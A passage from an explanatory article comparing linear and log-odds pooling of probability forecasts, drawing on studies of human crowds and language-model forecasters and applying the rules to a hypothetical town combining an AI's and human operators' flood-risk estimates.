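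The gap grows quickly as one source approaches 0 or 1. In this table the other source always reports 0.50.

| First source | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.350 | 0.333 |
| 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.251 | 0.031 |

Some comparisons find little difference in performance because the rules give similar results at moderate probabilities. In 1978, David Seaver compared the rules using 11 groups of four people who answered general trivia questions. The two averages performed about equally well, but the individual probabilities were all between 0.05 and 0.95.

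### Where log-odds did better

Allard and colleagues compared pooling rules on simulated data from two common models in earth science. The geometric pool and its relatives gave the best predictions, and the linear pool gave the worst. Earth science favours that result because its sources are typically different kinds of evidence about the same place, such as rock samples and a seismic survey. Agreement between such sources should usually raise confidence, but a linear pool can't raise confidence when its sources agree.

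In Satopää and co-authors' study of geopolitical forecasts, averaging log-odds also beat averaging probabilities, even without the extremising factor that gave the best results overall. The factor's advantage is harder to interpret because, according to *Aggregating forecasts*, the researchers fitted it to the data at hand and showed that their statistical assumptions about the forecasts didn't hold in the real data.

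A larger but informal comparison used 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. Lower is better for both scores.

| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Average log-odds, equal weights | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Average probability, more weight on recent forecasts | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Average log-odds, more weight on recent forecasts | 0.116 | 0.370 |

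Averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities on both scores and with both sets of weights. But giving recent forecasts more weight helped about twice as much as changing the rule. An owner who averages only tonight's probabilities will probably do better than one who averages log-odds but includes this morning's forecasts.

Part of the log-odds advantage may come from producing more extreme forecasts. With two sources, averaging log-odds never gives a probability closer to 0.50 than averaging probabilities does, and the same is usually true of larger groups. If a crowd is underconfident, the more extreme average scores better for that reason alone. The Metaculus crowd was clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards. A follow-up test on Metaculus questions extremised both averages, each by the factor that worked best for it in hindsight. Their Brier scores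 were then identical, and log-odds remained ahead only under the log score.

### Where averages did better

Overconfident sources reverse the result. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models that couldn't search the web for probabilities on questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money forecasting site. The main test used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff. Two of the rules learned how to combine the models' probabilities from 160 earlier questions. One was a logistic regression, which adds up the probabilities with fitted weights and converts the total to a probability, and the other was a small neural network.

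| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Average probability | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The average of log-odds did worse than the median. Among the ten cloud models, it scored 0.360, compared with 0.312 for the average probability. Among the five small local models, the scores were 0.378 and 0.340.

Always answering 0.50 would have scored 0.25, better than every individual model and every rule in the table except the logistic regression. When confident forecasts are this unreliable, a rule that gives probabilities further from 0.50 scores worse. Averaging probabilities beat averaging log-odds here largely because its forecasts stayed closer to 0.50.

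The same problem affects the learned rules. Douven attributes their success to differences in the models' errors. There is some evidence for this in the logistic regression, which tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', while accuracy made little difference. But a formula that Douven derived from the neural network scored 0.243 using only two models. It applies the logistic function to the difference between their probabilities, so its answer always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Much of its improvement over the plain average may come from avoiding confident answers. The logistic regression also beat the average on only 46 of the 94 questions, which suggests that its lead came from a few large improvements.

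In a comparison like this, leakage can distort the choice of which models to include. On the original 208 questions, many of which resolved before some models' cutoffs, the local models' average probability had a Brier score 36% worse than that of the cloud models' average. On the 94 clean questions, it was only 9% worse.

Peng and colleagues ran a much larger comparison using ForecastBench. They put their 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that every member had answered. In each group they found the model with the best Brier score, then checked whether pooling any two weaker models could match or beat it. They fitted the learned rules, which gave each model a coefficient of zero or more, on half the questions and scored every rule on the other half.

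| Rule | Groups where a pair matched or beat the best model (of 16) | Pairs that did so (of 1,121) | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 11 | 315 | 96% |
| Learned log-odds | 8 | 84 | 91% |
| Average probability | 8 | 70 | 66% |
| Average log-odds | 8 | 52 | 61% |
| Cautious log-odds, power 0.56 | 9 | 44 | 54% |
| Precision rule | 10 | 48 | 59% |

The two plain averages are nearly tied. The average probability produced more winning pairs, but the average log-odds produced 375 pairs within 5% of the best model's score, compared with 345 for the average probability.

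The precision rule averages probabilities, weighting each report by 1/[p(1 − p)] so that reports near 0 or 1 count more. It would give 0.892 for the barrier. Peng and colleagues also tested a related rule, the multiplicative pool with the sources' average probability as the prior. The two rules are algebraically identical when the reports differ by 0.4 or less, but for larger gaps the precision rule switches to milder weights. The precision rule succeeded in ten groups and the other rule in five, so the whole difference comes from questions on which the two models differed by more than 0.4. When reports are as far apart as 0.95 and 0.30, an owner should be wary of letting the more confident source dominate.

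The learned linear pool had nearly four times as many successful pairs as the learned log-odds pool, but its advantage may not come from averaging. Its coefficients don't have to sum to one, so it can also lower every forecast. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, with coefficients of 0.45 and 0.23. If both forecasts are 0.90, the pool gives 0.61, and if both are 0.50, it gives 0.34. The learned log-odds pool of the same two models turns 0.90 into 0.86 and can't change a shared 0.50, because it has no intercept. The linear version scored 0.152 and the log-odds version 0.173. If language models tend to overestimate how often the answer is "yes", only the linear rule could correct for it.

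The other results fit this explanation. In nine of the 16 groups, the coefficients of the best linear pair summed to between 0.66 and 0.80, and the learned linear pool matched or beat the best model in eight of them. In the other seven groups, the coefficients summed to about one, and the pool succeeded in only three. On finance questions, 82% of linear pairs succeeded, compared with 11% of log-odds pairs. On politics questions, the figures were 22% and 17%. In one finance group, the second model in the best linear pair had a coefficient of zero, so the pool was just Claude 3.5 Sonnet's probability multiplied by 0.54. Its Brier score was 0.201, compared with 0.247 for the best model in the group.

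A log-odds pool with an intercept would make the comparison fairer. Peng and colleagues did include an intercept when they recalibrated single models as a control, and the best recalibrated model equalled the best pair in only two groups. But they fitted the recalibration to the log score and the pools to the Brier score. Fitting and judging by the Brier score may also favour the linear pool. The gap between the two learned rules was much smaller with more models. With three models, one rule succeeded in 12 groups and the other in 11, and with four or five models both succeeded in 11.

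Peng and colleagues used the test questions to identify both the strongest model and the winning pairs, but an owner would have to choose a pair beforehand. The share of all pairs that succeeded, 28% for the learned linear pool, is therefore a better guide than these counts to how a pair chosen beforehand would do.

All these comparisons that use real forecasts pool people with people or models with models. The barrier case combines one human source with one AI source, so neither the Metaculus result nor Douven's applies directly, especially if the operators are underconfident and the AI is overconfident.

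### Rare and costly events

Suppose the town must decide whether to move patients out of the riverside hospital in case a dyke breaks. Moving them costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if the dyke breaks, so the town should move them if the probability of a break is above 0.10. The AI gives 0.01 and the operators give 0.50. The linear pool is 0.255, so the town should move the patients, but the geometric pool is 0.091, which is just low enough that it should leave them where they are.

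The geometric pool is more accurate than the average if the dyke breaks on fewer than about 17% of nights with these reports. A rate that low seems likely if the AI has good sensor data and the operators say 0.50 because they have no idea. It seems much less likely if the AI has never seen a dyke of this type fail. About 25 such nights would probably be enough to tell a break rate of 0.091 from one of 0.255, but a town might wait decades for that many.

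Lower probabilities make the record even less useful. If one source reports 0.0001 and the other 0.01, the linear pool is about 0.005 and the geometric pool about 0.001. Over 1,000 nights, the linear pool implies about five disasters and the geometric pool about one. If the true rate is 0.001, using the linear pool raises the average Brier score by only 0.00002, which is too small to detect in a contest of a few hundred questions. Yet a town that trusted the linear pool would be willing to pay five times as much for protection as one that trusted the geometric pool.

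The gap is smaller when all the sources agree that an event is unlikely. Luisa Rodriguez averaged four estimates of the chance of nuclear war in a given year: 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%. Averaging the probabilities gives 1.10%, and averaging the log-odds gives 0.84%. The difference is about a quarter of a percentage point, but the higher figure makes the expected loss 1.3 times as large.

The linear pool is more cautious than log-odds averaging when one source considers a disaster very unlikely, as with the hospital, but less cautious when a source is nearly certain of disaster. With reports of 0.95 and 0.60, for example, using the linear pool leaves the barrier open. An owner can get more caution in both cases by assigning a larger loss to the disaster.
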